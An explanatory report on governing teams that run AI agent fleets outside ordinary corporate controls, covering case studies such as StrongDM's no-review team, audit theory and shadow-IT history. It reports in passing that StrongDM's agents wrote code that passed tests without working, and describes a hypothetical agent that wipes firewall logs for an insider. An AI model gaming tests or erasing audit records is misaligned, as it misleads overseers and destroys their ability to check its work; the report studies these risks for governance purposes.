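# Governing internal teams that run AI agent fleets outside normal corporate controls

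## What is an agent fleet, and which company controls would normally apply to it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent fleet is a group of agents, from dozens to tens of thousands, that one team runs at the same time. Companies use agents to write and fix software, answer customers, check invoices and maintain servers. Nearly every company of any size has rules about who may change its systems, who must approve the changes and who reviews the records afterwards. Some companies have given a small team a fleet and exempted that team from some of these rules, either formally or just in practice. Judging such an arrangement requires knowing what the fleet does and what each rule was meant to prevent.

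### How one person runs many agents

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. A controlling program sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line, a database query or an email account. The model returns a request to use one of them, the program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model chooses its next step based on that result. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished, a limit is reached, or a person needs to answer a question. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) distinguishes agents from robotic process automation, which is older office software that repeats fixed steps in stable programs, and from copilots, which help with a task that a person is still doing. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher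 and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, emphasizes autonomous decisions and limited human supervision.

A model can affect a company only through the tools and credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) that somebody has attached to it, and attaching them is easy. *Nine AI Agents, One Human in Charge* (Gölles, 2026) describes a set-up for preparing meetings and quotes in which each agent is a folder containing a file with its role and rules, a permissions file, a task board and an inbox for incoming work. None of the nine agents may contact a customer. *My agent setup* (Arimura, 2026) describes six agents, one of which has root access, meaning full control, over the server they run on. That agent can create new agents, but it takes instructions only from Arimura.

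A fleet has more than six or nine agents, but it has the same parts. The number grows because agents can start other agents. Schneier and Sanders (2026) explain in *AI & Humans* how this works in Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic. A person types one instruction, and a lead agent splits the question into pieces and hands them to sub-agents, which run on a cheaper model and search in parallel. The sub-agents write their findings to a shared file store, and the lead agent can start another round if they haven't found enough.

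Published figures for how many agents one person can direct vary widely. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, Amazon's agent software, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, that a single engineer on the team might have as many as 50 running at once. Superset, which builds software for running agents in parallel, reports in *managing coding agents in parallel* that its own staff can reliably manage five to seven. Differences in review probably explain part of the gap. At Superset a person has to look over each agent's work, while at Kiro agents do some of the reviewing and fixing as well as the writing. In a much larger experiment, thousands of parallel agents built a web browser, FastRender, for the coding company Cursor (Willison, 2026). Osmani (2026), writing in March in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, notes that most developers were working with one assistant at a time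 only six months earlier.

An agent fleet can reach the systems a company runs on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists help-desk agents that reset passwords and grant access, coding agents that edit files and run commands, and coordinating agents that pass work between departments. Fleets can also reach payment systems and cloud accounts, where a command can create or delete servers. Much of this work needs privileged access, which is permission to read or change systems and data that are off limits to most staff.

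### One task, from instruction to live system

Suppose a web shop has been overcharging Norwegian customers for delivery. A support worker files a ticket, and an engineer passes it to an agent with a one-line instruction to find the cause, fix it, and refund whoever paid too much. The controlling program starts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. It gives the agent a copy of the shop's code and a credential for reading the order database. The agent searches the code, queries the orders and finds an out-of-date entry in a table of delivery rates. It starts one sub-agent to write tests and another to list the affected customers. It then edits the code and runs the tests, and when one fails, it edits the code again.

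So far nothing has changed for any customer. The agent now opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review and comment on before it joins the main version. Automatic checks run, a reviewer asks for a correction, and the agent makes it. After someone approves the change, it joins the main version, and a deployment system puts the new version on the live servers. Separately, the payment system receives the list of customers and sends their refunds from the company's account, and each customer gets an email. If the code is wrong, the engineer can usually restore the old version within minutes. Recovering refunds from the wrong people is slow, and the company cannot recall the emails.

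### The ordinary controls on that path

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) defines a control broadly, as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. The controls that matter for the delivery fix are a company's usual rules on access, change approval, review, logging and audit.

Least privilege means giving a person or agent only the access that the present task needs. The agent in the web shop needs to read orders and delivery rates, but not payroll. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account. Companies often break the rule for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person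 asking. A related lapse is standing access, which is permission that stays on whether or not anyone is using it. The alternative is to grant access for one task and then withdraw it.

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes or carries out a sensitive action may not also approve or record it. It guards against frauds in which a clerk invents a supplier, approves the supplier's invoice and pays it into a private account. If different people do those jobs, the clerk needs an accomplice. In the web shop, whoever draws up the refund list should not also release the money, both to prevent theft and because a second person may notice a mistake, such as half the customers on the list living in Sweden.

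Change control requires that changes to a live system be reviewed, approved and accompanied by a plan for reversing them. Companies need it because they cause many of their own failures. For example, an untested update might take a shop offline on its busiest evening, when nobody is sure what changed and nobody has kept the old version. Changes that are harder to undo deserve more procedure. Kam's team at Amazon uses the company's old distinction between "two-way doors", which are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are not, and Doerrfeld reports that the team scrutinizes one-way doors more closely.

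Code review is narrower. Another programmer reads the change and checks whether it does what its author says it does. This mostly catches honest bugs, but it also makes it harder for an insider to add a hidden way around the login page, since at least one colleague will have looked at the code.

An audit trail records who did what, when and on whose authority. Without one, the other controls help little after something has gone wrong. Most of its value depends on those it records being unable to alter it. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that installs software patches has broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The example shows how loose access can undermine an audit trail, even when the two seem to be separate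 concerns.

### The three lines

Internal audit checks whether the other controls exist in practice. The "three lines" model, the IIA's standard account of who is responsible for risk, describes where internal audit sits in a company.

The first line is the business. The managers who run the web shop own its risks, including the risk that an agent refunds the wrong people, and they can't pass that ownership to a specialist. The second line is the specialists in compliance, risk management and information security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board as well as to management.

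Auditors are more independent than second-line staff. According to the IIA's text, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever the organisation chart looks like, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. Auditors are independent because they answer to the board, have free access to people, data and records, and stay out of management's decisions. They also decline to vouch for anything they have recently run. These safeguards are needed because managers may sincerely report that their own controls work when they don't.

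The IIA published a new version of the Three Lines Model among its *Statements of Position* on July 8, 2026, addressed first to boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) finds the core structure intact. The boundaries between the lines are less clear than the numbering suggests, and GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* includes the complaint that the new wording makes them even vaguer. Agents make this complaint more relevant. A security team that uses a fleet to fix weaknesses across the company's code is changing live systems, which is first-line work, while colleagues still look to it for second-line challenge.

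### Exempt units

An exempt unit is a team inside a company that is free, formally or in practice, from some of the company's ordinary controls, though usually not all of them. For example, a team may skip code review but still need a finance manager's signature to spend money.

A chartered unit has a written exemption in which someone with authority has decided which rules don't apply, as at StrongDM, a security-software company where a small team works under a stated rule that people do not review its code. An auditor can check what such a team does against its charter. In a tolerated unit, managers know the team skips controls but don't intervene. Everyone may know, for example, that the data team shares one administrator password because a proper request takes three weeks, though no one has ever said this is allowed. An auditor then has only people's memories to rely on, and these tend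 to become less reliable after an accident. Nobody in charge knows about a hidden unit, so managers in the first line own a risk they have never heard of.

A team can be of more than one kind. For example, its charter may waive code review while its agents hold an undocumented key to the payment system.

Exemptions also arise without anyone deciding to grant them. In another Australian Signals Directorate scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. By the time an attacker gets in through a minor tool and starts approving payments, the agent has long had more access than least privilege allows, though no manager ever approved an exemption. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026)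 describes a second route. If a person has to register each agent before it can start, and agents may last only for one task, staff will either skip registration or run the agents where the rule doesn't apply. Oswal and Cadeddu sell a product that addresses this problem and offer no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

A team is not exempt from normal company controls just because its agents have wide access. At the software company Sentry, an agent named Junior does nearly every kind of job and contributes more code changes than any employee. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that Junior still opens pull requests as a colleague would, and that the surrounding software rejects any attempt to skip a required step.

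### Assumptions that agents strain

The ordinary controls grew up around human staff, and they lean on facts about people that nobody had much reason to write down.

Normally, each company account belongs to one person. Agents often work under a borrowed login, and Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every log will then show the agent's action as the person's own. Agents can also weaken separation of duties. If one of an engineer's agents proposes a change and another approves it, the record may show two names even though the same person is behind both. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human from agent activity. Companies can avoid this confusion. The agent Junior, for example, has its own account and email address, and each of its code changes also carries the name of the person who asked for it.

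An employee's account is tied to a job, which gives a fair idea of what the employee will try to do, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes. Booth and colleagues therefore list as an open question how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines a policy as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ) that gives the probability that a proposed action breaks a rule, where A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has taken, s\* the proposed action and Σ the shared state of the whole fleet. Ordinary access control uses only the identity and the type of action. It can let an agent read the customer list and send email, but it cannot also forbid the agent from emailing that list to a stranger.

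Normal company controls also assume that work happens at human speed. A dishonest clerk can push through only so many invoices in an afternoon, and a careless engineer can break only so much before a colleague notices. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a single agent action at between roughly a tenth of a second and several seconds. In one test, the developer of Bernstein, a program for running coding agents side by side, set ten agents to work on one release. All ten pull requests were open after about 25 minutes and included in the release after about 70, with some 12,000 lines of new code. To read every line within those 70 minutes, a reviewer would have had to read about 170 lines a minute. If a company keeps its approval step at this pace, the approver will either hold up the fleet or approve code without reading it.

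The last assumption is that when something goes wrong, a human can explain it. Auditors and investigators work largely by asking people why they did what they did. An agent may have stopped running long before anyone asks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, so repeating the task may not reproduce the mistake. When several agents each made part of a decision, it can be hard to tell which part was wrong. Agent software can keep a transcript of every step, which no employee does, but these transcripts are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and may still leave the agent's reasons unclear. The investigator then asks the engineer who gave the instruction, who may have typed only one line while supervising 49 other agents.

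## Why do firms exempt small units, and does the exemption pay?

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach which company systems. In July 2025 its technology chief, Justin McCarthy, formed an AI team with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, and the three wrote a charter in their first hour. McCarthy (2026) writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the charter's most important line was "Hands off". Nobody on the team may write or review code. He adds that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill, has room for improvement.

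The charter began as a hunch in late 2024, when McCarthy noticed that with a new version of Anthropic's model Claude, the work tended to improve as a long task went on. Earlier agents had piled up errors until the program stopped working. The team still made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began writing code that passed the tests without doing what it was supposed to do.

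A human reviewer might well have caught that. StrongDM's team relies instead on hidden scenarios, each describing something a user wants to get done, from start to finish. The team often stores the scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't fit their work to them. Simulated users run through the scenarios, and an AI model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably have satisfied the user. If 1,000 simulated employees ask for access to a shared folder and the judging model passes 970 of the runs, satisfaction is 97%.

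StrongDM's team had agents build working copies of six outside services that its product works with (Okta, which handles logins, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets). Thousands of test runs an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits and set off their abuse alarms. The team can also use the copies to rehearse failures that would be dangerous on the real services. McCarthy says that engineers had long wanted such copies but never asked for them because they knew their managers would refuse the expense.

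*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit in October 2025, when the team was three months old. It already had the copies running, and a swarm of simulated users was using them. The team has since released a coding agent, published as three specification files with no code, and a system of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' histories. That is a lot of output for three people, but McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores and no count of defects or incidents.

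### Other small teams with many agents

At OpenAI, three engineers started with an empty code repository in late August 2025 and decided that agents would write every line. Five months later, the team had grown to seven, and Lopopolo (2026) reported in *Harness engineering* about a million lines of code, roughly 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside the company. People may review changes but don't have to, and few checks can stop a change from merging. Agents review each other's work and can test each change in its own running copy of the product. Automatic rules reject code that breaks the product's prescribed structure. Lopopolo doesn't say whether anyone at OpenAI had to waive a company rule to make human review optional.

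Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in December 2025. In May 2026, Bun's creator moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that one engineer ran about 64 agents at the busiest point, for around $165,000 at list prices. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons the code was wrong, seeing only the change and not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner read a lot of the code, but one person could not have read a million new lines in that time. The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which has more than a million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on every platform, and after confirming that the tests were really running. The work was very fast, but Sumner describes no exemption from Anthropic's rules.

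GitHub, which Microsoft owns, promoted a similar project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, corrects the "one engineer" claim by noting that teammates built the parts that connect the software to other products and reviewed the work, though no person read all 800,000 lines. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the team moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite. InfoQ (2026), in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, counts 128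 pull requests and lists human review among the methods. The team worked fast, but none of these accounts documents an exemption from normal corporate controls.

The same is true of the Microsoft team behind Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. According to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026), the team's nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on October 21, 2026. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every one, and people focused on the riskier changes and cases where the reviewers disagreed.

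Lauren Tan, an engineer at Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has gone further and lets some 15 agents approve and merge their own code, according to Krylmark (2026) in *Sånn slipper hun løs en armé av KI-agenter*, an article in the Norwegian trade paper Digi. Tan used to watch every step, but one morning she woke to 20 finished and approved pull requests. This arrangement removes the separation of duties, though Krylmark doesn't report whether SpaceXAI formally exempted Tan from a rule requiring it or has no such rule.

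| Unit | People | Agents or spending | Output | Controls dropped | What replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM's AI team | 3 | Benchmark of $1,000 per engineer per day | Working demos in 3 months, later two public releases | Human code review, by written rule | Hidden scenarios, a model as judge, copies of six outside services |
| OpenAI's product team | 3, later 7 | No figure given | About 1 million lines in 5 months | Mandatory human review, most merge checks | Agent reviewers, automatic rules on code structure |
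| Bun rewrite | 1 | About 64 agents at peak, about $165,000 | 535,000 lines of old code ported in 11 days | Human reading of every change (no exemption documented) | At least two agent reviewers per change, existing test suite |
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | 1 main engineer and teammates | About $120,000 | Over 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks | Human reading of every line (no exemption documented) | Automated tests, alongside human review that did not cover every line |
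| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team | 9 | No figure given | 1,211 pull requests merged in one day | Human review of lower-risk changes (no exemption documented) | Automated checks and agent reviewers on every change |
| Lauren Tan at SpaceXAI | 1 | About 15 agents | 20 approved pull requests in one night | Approval by a second person | Agents test their own work, automatic checks |

Output in this group doesn't rise with the degree of exemption. Microsoft's team kept human review for risky changes and merged more pull requests in a day than OpenAI's team did in roughly its first four months. This comparison is rough because pull requests vary greatly in size.

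The two Rust rewrites are easier to compare. GitHub took about nine times as long as Bun, but most of the difference is in elapsed time. Toub estimates spending about three weeks on the project, which is not so far from Sumner's 11 days. GitHub presumably spent some of the extra weeks waiting for reviewers and some replacing the software piece by piece while customers were using it. Those weeks also produced 135 releases, so they shouldn't all be counted as delay caused by controls.

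### The case for exemption

A company that gives its engineers agents and changes nothing else may get very little for its money. Delivery records at Assembled, a software company, show that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after it adopted coding agents (Wang, 2026, *Code review bottlenecks*). Engineers said they felt much faster, and they opened more pull requests, but the company merged only slightly more of them because the time saved writing code was lost waiting for review.

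Trivial changes also wait in the same queue as important ones. At the backup company Rewind, which merged around 40 pull requests a day, a corrected typo waited for the same senior engineers as a change to the barrier between customers' data. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* calls this a terrible allocation of attention.

Lopopolo also argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can review them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". An agent can repair a small mistake within minutes of someone noticing it, while a day's delay holds up everything that builds on the change. Lopopolo concedes that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. Whether the policy is sensible also depends on what a mistake can affect. OpenAI's product was a test version with internal users and a few outside testers, so a bug mostly annoyed colleagues.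 StrongDM's product grants people access to company systems. If a bug let the wrong person read the payroll, an agent could correct the code in minutes but could not undo the disclosure.

A ban on human coding or review can also force a team to build whatever its agents need. OpenAI's team chose its rule for this reason. Engineers who can always fix the code by hand will do so without adding the missing test or instruction. Skunk Works, the secretive design shop of the aircraft maker Lockheed, is the usual precedent for freeing a small team from procedure.

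Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) argues that layered automatic checking is much easier to build from scratch than to add to existing software, especially for medium-sized teams. This helps to explain why companies exempt a new team instead of changing the rules for everyone. OpenAI's and Microsoft's teams both began with an empty repository. A new team also has no customers at first, so its early mistakes do little harm.

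However, a company can shorten the queue without exempting a team. Assembled and Rewind each built an AI reviewer that can approve low-risk changes, and left the rest to people. This exempts a type of change from human review, whoever makes it, and senior engineers still review changes to the customer-data barrier. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's experiment published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly argues that good tooling should direct human input to where it matters most. Long review queues are therefore a better reason to exempt low-risk changes, such as typo fixes, than to exempt a team like StrongDM's.

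### Do approvals make software safer?

Exempting a team from formal approvals would do little harm if those approvals never prevented much. The best-known evidence that approvals prevent little harm comes from DORA, a research group now part of Google that surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, Forsgren, Smith, Humble and colleagues asked roughly a thousand respondents how their organisations approve changes. They also asked how often respondents' teams release software, how long a change takes to go live, how long recovery from a failure takes and what share of changes fail. They used those four answers to sort teams into performance groups.

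Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group if their significant changes needed approval from outside the team, by a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves changes). That result is partly built into the measure, because waiting for a committee to meet lengthens the time a change takes to go live. But Forsgren and colleagues also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, had reported the same pattern from earlier surveys.

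I would not put much weight on this for an agent fleet, and an auditor shouldn't either.

The respondents graded their own organisations at a single point in time, and the survey can't separate cause from effect. A bank with fragile 30-year-old systems has good reason to require more approvals, and it would have slow releases and frequent failures even without them. Failing to find a link in such coarse answers also doesn't show that there is none. The survey also covered code written almost entirely by people rather than AI agents.

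Forsgren and colleagues did not recommend doing without review either. They favoured having a teammate review each change during development, backed by automated tests, over sending it to a distant committee afterwards. StrongDM abolished the teammate review that they would have kept. In DORA's 2023 survey, teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, which is a reason to speed reviews up rather than abolish them.

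There is some direct evidence that reviewers reject code written by agents. Microsoft kept its usual standards when it let a coding agent contribute to .NET, a widely used programming platform. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests in the main repository, and the team merged 535, or 61%. The other 39% is an upper limit on the share that review stopped, because some of those requests may still have been open or have become unnecessary. Even if review stopped only a fraction of them, a team without reviewers would have to catch a lot of unsuitable code in some other way.

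Reviewers also miss problems in agents' code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) in agents' changes than in people's. The code looks clean and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it easily. This kind of review therefore delays a company's work without giving it much protection.

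### Speed, stability and progress

In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of delivery and a 7.2% fall in its stability. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. These findings are self-reported correlations, so they are as open to doubt as the 2019 finding on approvals. They also describe ordinary teams, mostly under ordinary controls, using weaker models than those of late 2026.

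Accidentally in Code has published a rare month-by-month record of a small team's failures. Two people merged 31 pull requests in April 2026 and 931 in November. They made eight urgent repairs to the live product in August, seven of them for defects, then one in September, four in October and four in November. Only one of November's repairs fixed a defect, and the other three were urgent business changes. One urgent defect in 931 merges is a very good rate, though it leaves out any defect that nobody noticed or that could wait. The team consistently spends more on running automated tests than on AI.

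Sumner also counted 19 known regressions in the Bun rewrite, where something that used to work stopped working, and the team has fixed all of them. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic put it into its coding product, Claude Code, in June, and Willison later found the new Bun inside an installed copy. So the rewrite seems to have been a success, but it was unusually easy to check because the team could compare the new program with the old one and run a large existing test suite, which a team building a new product can't do.

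Estimates of the time saved deserve more suspicion than counts of bugs. Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand, Toub thinks GitHub's would have taken a whole team a year or two, and Lopopolo estimates that OpenAI's product took a tenth of the usual time. Nobody did the same work without agents for comparison. In a randomized trial that the evaluation group METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% is out of date, but programmers could still be misjudging how much time they save. Sumner also says that Bun would never have attempted the rewrite without agents. In that case, the company didn't save the salaries of three engineers, but it gained a better program for $165,000, which may be an excellent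 bargain.

More code doesn't necessarily bring a company closer to its goals. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, yet it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. If DeepMind's October account is right, writing code wasn't the lab's slowest step, and that is the step an exemption from code review would speed up.

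### StrongDM and its critics

Willison was impressed by StrongDM's team but called security software "the last thing you would expect" anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also worried about cost. At $1,000 a day, each engineer adds about $20,000 a month to the budget, or $60,000 for the team of three. He finds the method far less interesting at that price, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it, and competitors with their own agents could copy a new feature within hours.

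Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* is more critical of the testing. Human review works partly because the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. If one AI model writes the code and a similar model judges it, both may miss the same fault, and running more scenarios won't necessarily expose it. A satisfaction score of 97% is only as reliable as the model that gave it. A measure also tends to become less reliable when people or agents aim at it.

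The essay's other objections are about responsibility. If a hidden error lets an intruder in, it is unclear whether the engineers, the company or the supplier of the AI model should answer for it, since no person read the faulty code. A customer who asks how StrongDM made the product could get a truthful answer but have no standard for judging it. The usual software contract still disclaims liability in the same words as before. The essay accepts that agents may turn out to write better code than people, but its deeper objection is that nobody will remember how to read the code when it does fail.

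StrongDM's team has an answer to part of this. McCarthy recognised early that agents could game the tests, and the team uses the hidden scenarios to prevent it. Taylor, who created the copies of outside services, explained on the forum Hacker News that the team keeps each copy faithful by requiring it to work with the popular public software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. This is a strong check because the team's own agents didn't set the standard. But showing that the copy of Slack behaves like Slack can't show that StrongDM's product gives the right people access, and for that the team still relies on scenarios and a model's judgement. Neither McCarthy's account nor Taylor's explanation deals with liability.

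### What nobody has measured

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, GitHub, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Anthropic (which owns Bun), all of which sell agents or the models behind them. Their accounts are detailed, and some describe false starts frankly. But a team whose fleet wrecked a product is less likely to write about it, and nobody knows how many such teams there are.

The cost figures are also incomplete. GitHub's $120,000 leaves out the hours of the teammates who reviewed the work. According to Wroblewski, Sentry's agent Junior took a team of five and thousands of hours to build, and its creator advises most companies not to build their own. Some costs will only show up later. Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code before it gave that job to agents, and Lopopolo says nobody yet knows how well a codebase written entirely by agents will hold together over years.

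The largest gap is the cost of the failures the ordinary controls would have prevented. An exemption pays if the value of the time saved is greater than the cost of the substitute controls plus the added expected loss, (p₁ − p₀) × L, where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a serious failure with and without the ordinary controls, and L is the loss from such a failure. If an exemption saves a company $500,000 a year after paying for the substitutes, and a serious breach would cost $50 million, the exemption loses money if it raises the yearly chance of a breach by more than one percentage point.

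No company could tell from its own experience whether exempting a team from controls raises its yearly risk from 1% to 2%. Detecting that difference with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 2,300 team-years of records with the controls and as many without. StrongDM's team has existed for less than a year and a half, so a clean record over that period would not show whether the exemption was worthwhile or a serious mistake.

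A company could get some evidence sooner by having outside engineers review a random sample of the exempt team's changes after they merge. The reviewers would count the changes they would have blocked and rate how bad each one was. This would take a few days of senior engineers' time each quarter. None of these teams has published such a count.

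## What has shadow IT taught companies about teams that go around the rules?

StrongDM's technology chief helped write the AI team's rule against reviewing code, but companies have much longer experience with teams that never asked permission. Shadow IT, the technology that staff use for work without the IT department's approval or knowledge, is about as old as the office computer. Most of the staff who use it are trying to do their jobs better.

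### From spreadsheets to agents

Until the 1980s, a department that wanted a new report usually had to ask the people who ran the central computer and wait. Desktop computers and spreadsheets then let accountants build reports themselves. EDUCAUSE, an American association for university technology, describes departments that found the central finance systems old and awkward and built their own. Universities ended up with duplicate accounting books, extra work and unreliable data. In the 1990s many organisations moved finance, purchasing and staffing into shared enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, and staff then built spreadsheets to get around those. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the heads of US-listed companies to vouch for their financial controls, many companies began keeping lists of the spreadsheets behind their accounts.

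Because online software needed no installation, a sales manager could rent a customer database with a company card and have the team using it that afternoon. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) gives the example of an employee who uploads a file to Dropbox instead of applying for an official remote connection. Some companies blocked such services, while others gave departments the money and let them choose. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding by the consultancy Capgemini that more than 60% of companies had given departments direct control over some IT spending.

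Office automation robots, which spread in the later 2010s, could operate other programs by pressing their buttons. A payroll clerk could record the clicks needed to copy hours from one program to another, and a robot would repeat them every night under an ordinary employee's login. Nobody had to change either program, so the IT department might not learn about the robot until an update moved a button and the robot stopped working. Large companies often responded by setting up a central automation team that kept a list of robots and managed their passwords, while departments still decided what to automate.

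Employees needed only a web browser to use ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in May 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. Many companies later bought a business version, for which the supplier promised not to train its models on their data.

By 2026, the tool an employee starts using without permission may be an AI agent. It can work through the employee's own email, files and passwords, so IT doesn't have to grant it access. In a survey reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

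### What happens when nobody checks

Spreadsheets provide the longest record of errors in tools that only their authors have checked. Raymond Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, later updated) collects audits of spreadsheets in everyday use. In audits since the mid-1990s, roughly nine in ten spreadsheets contained errors. The samples were small and leaned towards large spreadsheets, but the result isn't surprising, because an author who gets one formula in a hundred wrong has a 95% chance of making at least one error in a spreadsheet with 300 formulas (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Most such errors do little damage, but JPMorgan's traders were relying on a risk model that ran on faulty spreadsheets when they lost billions in 2012.

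Review catches most spreadsheet errors but not all of them. Panko also asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, they found 63%, and in groups of three they found 83%.

People's confidence in software they built is a poor substitute for having someone else review it. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, cite studies in which people rated applications they had built themselves higher in quality. The same people also made better decisions with those applications, presumably because they understood them. An engineer who directs an agent fleet may be just as confident in the code without understanding it, because agents wrote it.

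### A shadow system that worked

Some shadow systems have served their users very well. In 1996 an academic at Central Queensland University in Australia started Webfuse, a system to support teaching in one faculty. One of its most popular features loaded students' final results into the university's ERP system. Without it, staff had to read a report line by line to find any results that had failed to load, and a course could easily have 2,000 results. One academic said that with Webfuse the job took two clicks and a look at the errors.

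For *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) interviewed 17 people about the shadow system Webfuse, including its developers and users, IT staff and senior managers, and compared their answers with emails and policies. Managers complained that the system was "feral". But one manager in the IT division admitted that Webfuse would probably have been less successful under the division's control, because academics' needs weren't among the division's priorities.

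Senior managers worried most about the "Hit by a Bus" scenario, in which the one person who understands a system disappears. The Webfuse team had largely dealt with this by keeping its documentation current and making sure that no member had essential knowledge the others lacked. The faculty formally recognised the team, and each member had an official job description.

In August 2003, someone told senior management that Webfuse was presenting inaccurate information. Management ordered parts of it shut down immediately, and the team complied, although many staff needed those parts to run their courses. Senior academics protested, the university established that the report was a misunderstanding, and management reversed the order. The order was a mistake, but it shows an advantage of Webfuse's visibility. Managers knew whom to call and the team obeyed, so management could have shut those parts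 down just as quickly if the information really had been wrong.

Later a senior manager left, and the successor was hostile to Webfuse. Interviewees believed this led the university to move the system and its team into the IT division. The division assigned team members to other projects, and when Behrens was writing, many people doubted that Webfuse would survive.

This is a single case. Behrens worked at the university and chose Webfuse partly because outsiders rarely get access to shadow systems. A badly run system whose owners were hiding it would have been much harder to study, so this kind of research may over-represent successes.

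### Why staff do it, and when it stops being shadow IT

Haag and Eckhardt define shadow IT as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their jobs without the organisation's explicit approval or even its knowledge. Their short overview of earlier research traces shadow IT partly to the person, who may be skilled or inventive, and partly to the situation, such as an official tool that gets in the way. Employees also use shadow IT because their colleagues do. If the whole team already coordinates on WhatsApp, a new member will probably use it too.

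Klotz and colleagues reviewed 107 papers published between January 2000 and August 2018. Shortcomings in official systems and poor understanding between IT and other departments each appear as a cause in 41% of the papers, and a slow IT department appears in 21%. These percentages measure how often researchers discussed each cause, not how strong it is. Most of the papers are qualitative, usually based on interviews or case studies, and only five used experiments.

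Two findings in the review suggest that a better official tool or a stricter rule may not solve the problem. In one study, people found the official system equally useful whether or not they used a shadow system. In another, 80% of employees who broke IT standards did not know they were doing so.

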